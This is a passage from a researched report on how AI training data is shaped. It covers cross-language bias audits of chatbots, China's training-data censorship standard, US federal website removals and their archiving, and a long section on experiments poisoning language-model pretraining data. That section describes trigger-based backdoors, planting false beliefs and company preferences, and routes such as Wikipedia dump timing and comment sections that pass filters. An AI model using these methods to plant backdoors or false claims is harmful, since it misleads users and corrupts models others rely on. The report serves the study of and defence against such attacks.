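The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Before publication, the team repeated three of the studies on models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports that all of them still gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The local-language advantage tended to be larger for countries with less press freedom, with a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 and China.

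Messing also reports that newer models complete state-media phrases much more often than older ones. This is plausible because larger models memorise more, but the team also changed the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the companion site, the original scoring compared only the beginning of a model's output, while the new scoring accepts a match anywhere in it. The team rescored the old outputs with the new method, but the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and had instructions to continue the text without comment. Longer outputs have more chances to match, so part of the increase could come from the method. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is more reliable, and in that comparison models still completed state phrases at least as often.

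Refusals also complicate the cross-country results. The team now leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 33.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so the DeepSeek results cover only the questions it answered in both languages.

To compare the models with one another, Messing kept the language fixed and had an AI judge choose between pairs of answers from nine models. He then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength s so that

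P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the model most favorable to China in both English and Chinese. Some of its English answers contained official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". An audit that only compares a model's answers across languages would underestimate this kind of slant, because a model that praised the government equally in both would show no gap. Chinese law applies directly to the training data that DeepSeek's developers use.

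### China's standard for training data

In April 2025 the Chinese government issued a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on November 1. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation of the final text under the same title in 2026. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard is mainly for AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people.

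It treats each domain name, data supplier or open dataset as a separate source. A company must take a random sample from a source before collecting it. If more than 5% of the sampled content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the company may not collect from that source. The company must sample again after collection, and may not train on the source if the share is above 5%.

Suppose 6% of a news site's 100,000 articles contain banned content. An AI company can't train on any of the site, including the 94,000 acceptable articles. If the share is 4%, the company can use the site but must remove the 4,000 banned articles, because the standard requires filtering of all training data. The 5% limit is therefore most likely to exclude sources that cover politics often and freely.

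An appendix defines 29 categories of banned content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the "national image", undermining national unity and social stability, and spreading false and harmful information. These eight also cover terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other 21 are forms of discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy.

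The appendix has two more categories, for inaccurate and unreliable content, but these do not count toward the 5% limit, so a source full of harmless mistakes can pass while another fails for making China look bad.

The standard describes two checks for the filtered data. People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable, so no more than 160 of 4,000 can fail. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data with keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% must pass. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, with 200 or more for each of the eight political categories, and the company should update it every week. A compliant corpus can still contain a good deal of banned text, since 2% of a billion documents is 20 million.

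The standard also requires several sources for each language. A company that needs foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the text gives no ratio. The Chinese word for "foreign" in this rule includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, where most of Chinese Wikipedia's editors live. The standard does not ban Wikipedia. Most of its articles cover subjects such as towns, animals and films, so it might well stay under 5%, and the company would then have to filter out articles like the one on the Tiananmen protests. The filtered copy would resemble Qiuwen Baike but would exist only on the company's servers.

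Filtering and press control reinforce each other. Suppose that 24 of every 100 documents about a party meeting contain official wording, about the highest match rate in CulturaX. If a filter removes 20 critical documents from the other 76, the official share rises to 24 of 80, or 30%, without anyone adding propaganda.

A company also can't solve the problem by having its chatbot refuse every political question. The standard calls for at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, history, national image and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of all 31 types of risk. Developers therefore need text that discusses the political system in acceptable terms, and state media supplies plenty.

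A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of the 2024 draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The final text covers companies' assessments of their own data and assessments by outside bodies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* (2025), companies must label the data with its source, including web addresses and the names of datasets and organizations. Researchers who worry about data poisoning also want such records, but under this standard the records help companies show the authorities where their text came from, and the public does not see them.

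### How far the authorities enforce it

The standard is labeled GB/T, meaning it is recommended and companies have no direct legal duty to follow it. In practice they may have little choice, because Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services that can influence opinion to register with the authorities, and the standard sets out what to prepare. Bit Wise described the process in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, based on the May 2024 draft. Companies submit their keyword list, test questions and data-labeling rules. They run the required tests themselves, and almost none had hired an outside agency. The authorities then run their own tests before a service can launch.

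The authorities test what a model says, which is much easier than inspecting billions of documents. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use banned data and conceal it. CSET also doubts that the stricter rules can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely and releasing models so quickly. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba asked for looser control of training data, with more restrictions on output to compensate.

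Enforcement of the rules on model output seems fairly strict. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, said that provincial regulators often demand better scores than the standard requires. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions rather than the required 2,000.

Registration is routine. China Briefing counts more than 700 generative models registered by the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 in January and February. A registration shows that a service satisfied the regulator, but not what the company removed from its corpus. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes a shift from writing rules to active supervision. domain-b's *China launches 4-month AI audit targeting data security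 and misuse risks* reports a 2026 campaign in which regulators were expected to look at where companies get their data. The authorities do not seem to have published the results of any inspection of a training corpus.

The models' behavior provides a little evidence of what their training data contains. A reader of Bit Wise's article described asking DeepSeek about a highly sensitive subject and watching it begin to answer, then delete the whole reply. Presumably a separate filter deleted the text after the model produced it. If so, the model had learned something about the subject, and filtering of the training data had not removed every trace of it. One user's experience can't show how much was missing. Researchers could learn more by running Chinese models with public weights, without the company's filters, and testing whether they can continue well-known passages that the standard would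 ban.

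## Experiments on planting claims in training data

Waight and colleagues could choose when Llama 2 saw scripted news and exclude other text. Someone who plants text on the web can do neither, since the text must first pass a developer's filters and the model then learns from it among billions of other documents. Several teams have tested how much planted text it takes to change a model by mixing known amounts into a training corpus. Their models are small by current standards, and their main results are easy to misread.

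### The 2023 estimate for Wikipedia

A false edit that gets into a Wikipedia dump stays there even after someone reverts it on the site. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could use this to alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a dump. They counted only one attempt per article and made cautious assumptions about how often an edit would come after the dump process had passed the article, or a patroller would revert it before the process arrived. The median estimate for the other language editions was 8.2%. Dumps of smaller editions take less time, so their timing is easier to predict.

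These estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they rest on edits from 2021 and 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement. The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing and suggested remedies such as delaying each dump's release.

Wikipedia also makes up a much smaller share of modern corpora than it used to. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) combined the 6.5% with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the corpus for the first OLMo models, and concluded that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of that corpus. Encyclopedia text is 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mixture, so the same calculation gives about 0.003%, roughly a hundredth as much. Developers who repeat Wikipedia several times are more exposed. With Wikipedia's 0.2% share in the first phase of Soofi S, the result would be 0.013%.

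Carlini and colleagues used images in their own training experiment and did not test whether false edits would change a language model. When they altered 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the training set, an image-recognition model mislabeled their chosen picture 60% of the time.

### What 250 documents did

The most quoted number in this field, 250 documents, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed at every size with 100.

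The planted documents did not contain a false claim. They taught the models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. After the trigger, the models wrote gibberish. Without it, they wrote normally. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that a model considers unlikely:

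perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers treated a perplexity increase of 50 after the trigger as a sign of clearly damaged text, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200.

Larger models needed no more planted documents than smaller ones. This was surprising because earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to attack. The 250 planted documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text.

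This result probably depends on the trigger. When the trigger is an odd phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus, extra clean text doesn't teach the model another meaning for it, so the planted documents keep their effect. A false claim about a war, however, is contradicted by every accurate article on the subject.

The result does not show that 250 web pages could change what a chatbot presents as true, though people, including DFRLab, quote it that way. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, calls the behavior low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviors. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried something harder, planting a backdoor that would make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. They used 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as in the 250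 documents, but their models did not learn to comply reliably.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived chatbot training even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the corpus.

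Newer work suggests that the effect of planted documents depends on more than their number. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) examined fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers taught models to reply in German to someone called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 planted examples but not from 400. The minimum appeared to depend on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before adjusting its weights. At a batch size of 128, adding clean examples weakened the effect once the average batch held less than one planted example. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to planted gibberish and foreign-language text also depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

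### Preferring one company to another

Changing a model's beliefs is closer to what a propagandist wants, since it affects everyone who asks about the subject and requires no trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. They planted imitation conversations in which the assistant always favored one side, which for the facts was the wrong one. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. The models still favored the planted side after two rounds of later training, one on example conversations and one on pairs of better and worse answers. The study's other well-known figure, 0.001%, applies only to making models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not test beliefs at that rate.

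*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested planted claims about three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers that favored one company, planted 40 of them, and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on filtered web text, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned the models, which means training them on example conversations, without any planted text.

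The researchers scored each model by checking whether it gave a higher probability to an answer that favored the planted company or to the same answer with the names swapped. A model trained without the planted text chose the planted company a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning.

| Model size | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
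|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the effect before tuning nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, perhaps because the larger models saw more planted text. Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so this rate meant 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest and 520,000 for the largest. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million model at 0.001% both saw somewhat under 300,000 planted tokens, and they moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, they moved by 18.6 and 17.6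 points. The share of planted text differed tenfold within each pair, but the effect was nearly the same. The match is only rough, since the 150-million model moved 16.0 points on 600,000 planted tokens and the 1.3-billion model moved 11.2 points on 520,000. Still, the amount of planted text seems to matter for preferences too, at least when little in the rest of the corpus argues the other way.

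Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and it removed more from the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. The two largest models kept a shift of one to three points. This was measured with 20 test questions for each of three pairs and did not grow with the amount of planted text, so much of it could be chance.

That conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose larger models kept their planted preferences. The amount of planted text probably doesn't explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 52 million planted tokens at the highest rate, about half as many as the models in the earlier study. The two teams used different data for the later training and asked about different things, and either could matter.

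The format of the planted text also mattered. Most planted texts were transcripts of a user and an assistant, the format in which people later question a chatbot. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels and left only a question and its answer, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points at the 0.1% rate, but after instruction tuning the shift was −0.3 points. Propaganda sites publish articles, which look even less like a chat.

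The experiment also made learning easier than a real corpus would. All the planted tokens in each model's training data came from forty short texts, so even at the lowest rate the largest model must have been trained on each text more than 200 times. The researchers added the texts after filtering, so no deduplication step could remove the copies.

The researchers separately estimated how much planted text would get through a developer's filters. They found pages in Common Crawl with reader comments, replaced the comments with their own text on saved copies, and ran the copies through the filters used for Olmo 3, without publishing anything on live websites. About 0.13% of all pages would both accept a comment and enter the corpus with the comment intact. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same corpus, 0.067%, so an attacker could reach more documents through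 comments than by editing the encyclopedia. But 0.13% is an upper limit on the share of the corpus an attacker could reach, since nobody could post on every page with a comment section.

Many developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages. About two-thirds of the planted preferences survived this process, but planted gibberish did not.

### Overwriting a fact the model already knows

Many of the claims governments want to change are ones a model has already learned correctly from thousands of texts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether repeating false claims could replace such knowledge. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. In each run, a fixed share of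 the texts gave a wrong answer, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah.

The researchers defined a belief as a preference between the two answers:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

If a model gives "cheetah", the true answer, a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.1, ΔLL is log 6, or about 1.8 using natural logarithms. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, ΔLL falls to about −0.9. The model's belief has then flipped, because it gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

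| Share of the texts with the wrong answer | Models' wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The summary at the start of the paper groups these results together, stating that "moderate" shares of 50–100% flip over 55% of answers, but at 50% the rate was about half that. As false texts increased, wrong answers replaced correct ones, while the share of unclear answers stayed at about 25–35%.

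A model often kept the correct answer for a long time and then switched within a few steps. When all the texts were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps, or at most about a million tokens. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear answers more often than the planted one.

These percentages are the shares of true and false texts about a fact, not shares of a corpus. The training data contained only texts about the chosen facts, so 10% false is far more concentrated than anything a propagandist could achieve in a whole corpus. The researchers did not add instruction tuning afterward, so they did not test whether flipped facts would survive in a chatbot.

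Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones, even though the model had presumably seen the common ones far more often. This suggests that obscure subjects are not the easiest to corrupt, but every fact in the experiment appeared in a similar number of training texts. On the web, an obscure fact has few accurate texts to compete with the false ones, so false texts can make up a much larger share.

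### Plausible claims last longer

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how firmly a model holds a planted claim. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained a finished chatbot, Llama 3.3 70B, on the mixture. When a planted claim was plausible, the model used it in related tasks and defended it. The model usually held its position when another model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

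Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the error when the researchers asked it to find one in a text that stated the false law. If the same pattern holds for politics, a model will probably accept a false account of who shelled a village more easily than a claim that the war did not happen.

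Training on many kinds of text, such as articles, textbooks and papers, produced beliefs that spread to related questions much better than training on paraphrases of one description. A state media system that reports the same story through many outlets supplies more variety than a site that copies one article 837 times.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on a different false claim, using 10,000 documents per claim. The copies became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, a side effect that a developer might notice in testing.

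### The story outlasts the number

In most of these studies, researchers ask a model directly about the planted claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) instead tested how models use the claim in a guessing game. They trained eight models on texts that gave false capitals for several countries, with 1,000 statements per country, and trained matching models on the same texts with the true capitals. Each game has a board of eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then picks the country's capital from the model's answers.

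In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the models preferred the false one in 95.8–100% of cases, but in the game the false capital's share of choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than in the matched models. A model can repeat "The capital of France is Berlin" and still mostly reason as if it were Paris. Conversely, in the two smallest models, some facts still passed the direct test after 500 statements per country, but many of the wrong choices in the game concerned those same facts. Asking a chatbot a few factual questions is therefore a poor way to find out whether planted text has affected it.

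Simple repairs did not work reliably either. When the researchers continued training on text that no longer mentioned the affected countries, the model gave the false capitals more often, on 146 of 165 test prompts instead of 121. Training on the true capitals restored the correct answer in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but the model then chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training. This result comes from three runs of one model and applies to false statements that had replaced the true ones. When the false statements stood beside the true ones, as they usually do on the web, the score after correction was 82.7%.

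The second half of the study used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire offenses of all kinds and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the text in that run. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

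The model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after neutral training and three of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133.

To separate the effect of the count from that of the wording, the researchers wrote new passages that paired the true or false count with accurate ("charged") or misleading ("arrested for arson") wording. The misleading wording led to claims of arson arrests in 58.3% of answers even when the passages gave the true count of 24. The accurate wording never did, even with the false count of 183.

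The exact number also appeared less often as training on the posts continued, falling from 22 of 48 replies to three, but the model kept overstating how many people police had charged. The posts did not cause all of that error, because models not trained on them often overstated the count too.

The false death toll of 800 in an encyclopedia article may therefore be less durable in a model than many other planted claims. Ruwiki's editors often change the wording but not the numbers, for instance by removing the reason for sanctions. If the bushfire result holds more widely, such edits are likely to last longer. Fact-checkers who search for wrong figures will also miss them.

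### Forty thousand pages in two billion

None of these experiments reproduced a real campaign, so people who want to know whether one matters have to compare its share of the training data with the rates tested. That comparison does not work, for several reasons. DFRLab counted 40,000 Pravda pages in a Common Crawl release of about two billion, or 0.002%. That is twice the lowest rate tested by Graf and colleagues, a rate that shifted their largest model by 11 points, and more than twelve times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. If the percentages were comparable, the Pravda network would already have enough text to change any model trained on the crawl.

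The first problem is that the 0.002% is a share of web pages before filtering, while both experiments report shares of the tokens a model trained on. Olmo 3's developers started with 104 releases and kept about 4% of the documents. If the Pravda pages had appeared in only one of those releases, their share of the raw total would fall to about 0.00002%. If the crawler had collected them again every month, deduplication would have removed most of the repeats.

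The numerator also differs. In the experiments, every planted text pushed the model in one direction on one subject, while the 40,000 Pravda pages cover whatever Russian officials and media said that month, including much routine news. If 200 of those pages repeated the same false claim, they would make up 0.00001% of the release.

The number of pages that contradict the claim also matters. If 20,000 pages in the release contradict it, the 200 false ones are about 1% of the pages on the subject, a tenth of the lowest share that Churina and colleagues tested. But if the claim concerns an invented Danish pilot whom only propagandists have written about, the same 200 pages could be almost everything the model learns about him. The 200 pages are the same share of the whole crawl in both cases, so that share doesn't distinguish them.

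The Pravda pages look more dangerous when measured by number of tokens rather than by percentage of the training data. If each page holds 500 tokens, the 40,000 pages contain 20 million, nearly 40 times the 520,000 that affected the largest model in Graf and colleagues' lowest-rate test. If only the number of planted tokens mattered, a larger crawl would offer no protection. But those 520,000 tokens were 40 short texts repeated many times, all about a choice between two companies, and instruction tuning then erased most of their effect.

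A developer could settle more of this than outsiders can. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs at several rates, then check which ones survive training. The same method would work for invented facts about fictional places. The company would plant a known number of documents stating each fact and a known number contradicting it. No company seems to have published such a test on a full-size model.

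## United States government websites since 2025 and the archives that copied them

The experiments on planted text all added something to a corpus, but a government can also remove text, and it has no filter or patroller to get past on a website it owns. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, US agencies took down thousands of pages on health and others on climate. Doctors' and farmers' groups sued, and court orders and settlements restored much of the material. Several groups of archivists had started copying federal websites months before the removals.

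### The health pages

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to recognize two sexes and required agencies to remove statements promoting "gender ideology". Nine days later, the acting director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, gave every agency until 5 p.m. on January 31 to take down websites and social media accounts that promoted it. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then removed, without notice, pages and datasets on HIV, contraception, teenagers' health and the design of clinical trials. The CDC later posted a statement that it was modifying its website to comply with Trump's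 orders.

Some pages returned within days. Becker's Hospital Review's *Court finds HHS wrongly scrubbed agency webpages* reports that certain words were missing from them, and Axios' *Judge orders federal health websites restored* (2025) reports that readers could not tell what had changed.

Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued on February 4. One member, Stephanie Liou, said she would have used the CDC's pages to deal with a chlamydia outbreak at a Chicago high school. Another, Reshma Ramachandran of Yale, said that looking for substitutes would use up part of a 20-minute appointment. On February 11 Judge John Bates gave the agencies until the end of the day to restore the pages the group had listed.

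In July Bates struck down OPM's memo and the instructions that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had based on it. Law&Crime's *'Ill-conceived from the beginning'* quotes him describing officials as "acting first and thinking later". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then had the plaintiffs list every HHS page they relied on, and ordered the agencies to restore any page they had changed because of the two directives to its version from 12:00 a.m. on January 29.

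The list had 222 pages. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ Seventh Compliance Report* (2025), by August 29 the agencies considered 167 pages compliant and 22 outside the order. The CDC still had to review the other 33. The agencies blamed the delay on staffing and the layers of approval needed to change a federal website. They filed their final report on December 12, more than ten months after the removals. The plaintiffs could list only pages they used, so the order did not cover everything that had disappeared.

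Two other lawsuits had similar results. In a settlement with the Washington State Medical Association and other groups, HHS agreed to restore more than 100 websites and resources, some of them also on the Doctors for America list, as Stobbe (2025) reported in *Trump administration agrees to restore federal health data and websites*. Two doctors brought the other lawsuit after their articles disappeared from a government website on patient safety. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Schiff v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, they alleged that the articles were removed only because they contained the words "LGBTQ" and "transgender". In May 2025 a Massachusetts judge found that the doctors would probably prove "a textbook example of viewpoint discrimination", and the agency reposted the articles four days later.

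Many restored pages carried a disclaimer. KFF Health News' *HHS Will Restore Webpages With DEI* quotes one that calls any information on the page promoting gender ideology "extremely inaccurate and disconnected from truth". Bates left the disclaimers in place because the plaintiffs had not shown that the wording injured them. A doctor looking up contraception on such a page would find the same guidance as before, under a notice that the department rejects part of it, without specifying which part.

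### Climate pages and the World Factbook

On January 30, 2025, the Department of Agriculture's head of digital communications told staff to "archive or unpublish any landing pages focused on climate change" by the end of the next day. Farmers had used the pages to find financial help and look up climate risks. An organic farmers' association and two environmental groups sued over the removals on February 24 (Climate Litigation Database, *Northeast Organic Farming Association of New York v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*). On May 12, nine days before a court hearing, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told the judge that the Department of Agriculture would restore everything listed in the complaint and expected to be largely finished in two weeks. A February 2026 settlement also required the Department of Agriculture to hand over data behind a map of climate risks to forests.

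The national climate assessments are reports on how climate change affects the country, and a 1990 law requires one at least every four years. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the several hundred people working on the sixth. At the end of June, the website that hosted the earlier five went offline. The White House said that NASA would host the reports, but NASA later said it had no legal obligation to do so. A copy of the 2023 report remained in the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's online library. The dismissals did more lasting damage than the loss of the website, because nobody can copy a report that was never completed.

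The CIA closed its World Factbook, a reference work on the world's countries, on February 4, 2026. The book began in 1962 as a classified manual and went online in 1997, according to the Nebraska Library Commission's *R.I.P to the World Factbook* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the announcement gave no reason for the closure, but that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, had promised to end programs outside its core missions. Ratcliffe's promise is a plausible explanation, and nothing in the announcement suggests censorship.

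When the CIA stopped updating the Factbook, it also removed the archived earlier versions and redirected every page to the closure notice, as Willison (2026) found in *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell*. *CIA terminates World Factbook, overthrowing reference regime* (Kaur, 2026) describes a geography teacher whose sixth-grade students were about to compare the economies of Honduras, El Salvador and Nicaragua when they found the notice instead. An online publisher can withdraw a reference work from every reader at once, whereas the Soviet publisher had to ask its subscribers to cut out the Beria pages.

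### The government's reasons

The administration argued that voters had elected a president with a policy on sex and gender, and that federal websites should reflect it. HHS told Stobbe that it was still committed to removing "radical gender and DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology" from federal programs. Bates accepted much of this. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies’ Webpages, Data* quotes him as writing that the government "is free to say what it wants". He objected to the procedure, because the agencies had given almost no reasons and had not considered the doctors who relied on the pages. He sent both directives back to the agencies, which could still write better-reasoned ones.

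Every administration also revises its websites. The new administration replaces the White House site on inauguration day, and the National Archives keeps the old one. In April 2017, during Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency took down its main climate change pages, and Joe Biden's administration brought a climate site back in 2021. A report on American history by Trump's 1776 Commission disappeared from the White House site the day Biden took office.

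The 2025 removals stand out for their speed and for the type of page removed. OPM allowed two days, and HHS instructed its staff on the day of the deadline. Clinicians were using many of the pages to treat patients, and some had been online for decades, whereas readers expect policy statements to change with a new president. Without a count for each transition, it is harder to say whether the 2025 removals were also larger than earlier ones. Researchers could make those counts from the web archives of those years.

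### How open the changes were

American officials acted more openly than Ruwiki's editors, who rewrite articles under Wikipedia-like branding. Trump published his order, the CDC admitted that it was changing its site, and the CIA announced that the Factbook was closing. The administration also had to defend itself in court and mostly complied with the rulings, while editors of Russian and Chinese Wikipedia have no such legal remedy.

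Agencies were less open about smaller changes. The Agriculture Department gave its instruction in an internal email, and readers of a republished health page had no list of what staff had removed. Bates criticized the agencies for deleting whole pages when they could have removed "an offending word or statement". Smaller edits would have served doctors better by leaving them the rest of the guidance, but readers would have been much less likely to notice them, and the courts might never have heard about them.

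### How the archives worked

The End of Term crawl is the largest of the archives. Libraries and research organizations run it around each presidential election to save federal websites. The Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025) dates the first crawl to 2004. In June 2024, more than four months before the election, the National Archives was inviting agencies to suggest websites for the latest crawl, so the crawl was not a reaction to Trump's victory.

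The work has four main steps:

1. The General Services Administration, which manages federal web domains, supplies a list of them. The organizers add addresses from earlier crawls.
2. Agencies nominate lesser-known pages that the list would miss, as National Archives' *Announcing the 2024 End of Term Web Archive Initiative* (2024) explains.
3. Crawlers visit the addresses and follow links from them. They cover .gov and .mil sites, federal pages on commercial domains, and some social media.
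4. The crawlers save each response from a server in a standard format, together with its address and the time of the visit.

Six groups crawled government websites from September 2024 to April 2025, so the collection includes pages from both before and after the January removals. *End of Term 2024 Dataset* (Alam and Phillips, 2026) lists the groups as the Internet Archive, Common Crawl, the University of North Texas, Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, the software project Webrecorder and ArchiveTeam, a loose collective of volunteers. The compressed files total 2,290 terabytes, roughly four times the combined size of all earlier crawls, which the National Archives put at a little over 500 terabytes.

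Harvard's lab also copied data.gov, the government's catalog of public datasets. Library Journal's *Harvard Law School Library Innovation Lab Preserves Federal Data* reports that the lab began collecting in 2024 and opened the archive on February 6, 2025, less than a week after the health pages disappeared. The archive now holds 311,604 datasets totaling 17.9 terabytes, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Data.gov Archive Search*. The lab planned to update it daily as agencies added datasets.

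Other volunteers looked for material that these collections might miss. After Trump's first election, librarians and programmers held "data rescue" events at universities to download environmental data. In 2025 data librarians organized the Data Rescue Project, which keeps a public list of saved federal datasets so that volunteers do not copy the same ones twice.

Harvard's archive also uses digital signatures, according to the lab's announcement on Practice Source, *Harvard Law School Library Innovation Lab Announces Launch of Data.gov Archive*. In a typical signature scheme, software calculates a hash, a short code computed from the whole file, and signs it with the library's secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the library signed that hash, then calculate the hash of their own copy and compare the two. If someone has changed even one digit in a table of infection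 rates, the hashes will differ. The signature cannot show that the agency's original figures were right.

### What an archived copy can prove

An archived copy is evidence of what a web page displayed on a given date. If crawlers saved different versions of a page on January 10 and February 3, someone changed it between those dates. The copies do not record who changed it, in how many steps or why. A wiki's revision history records the precise time and account for each edit, but the wiki's operators keep that record. Outsiders keep the web archives, so a government cannot quietly alter them.

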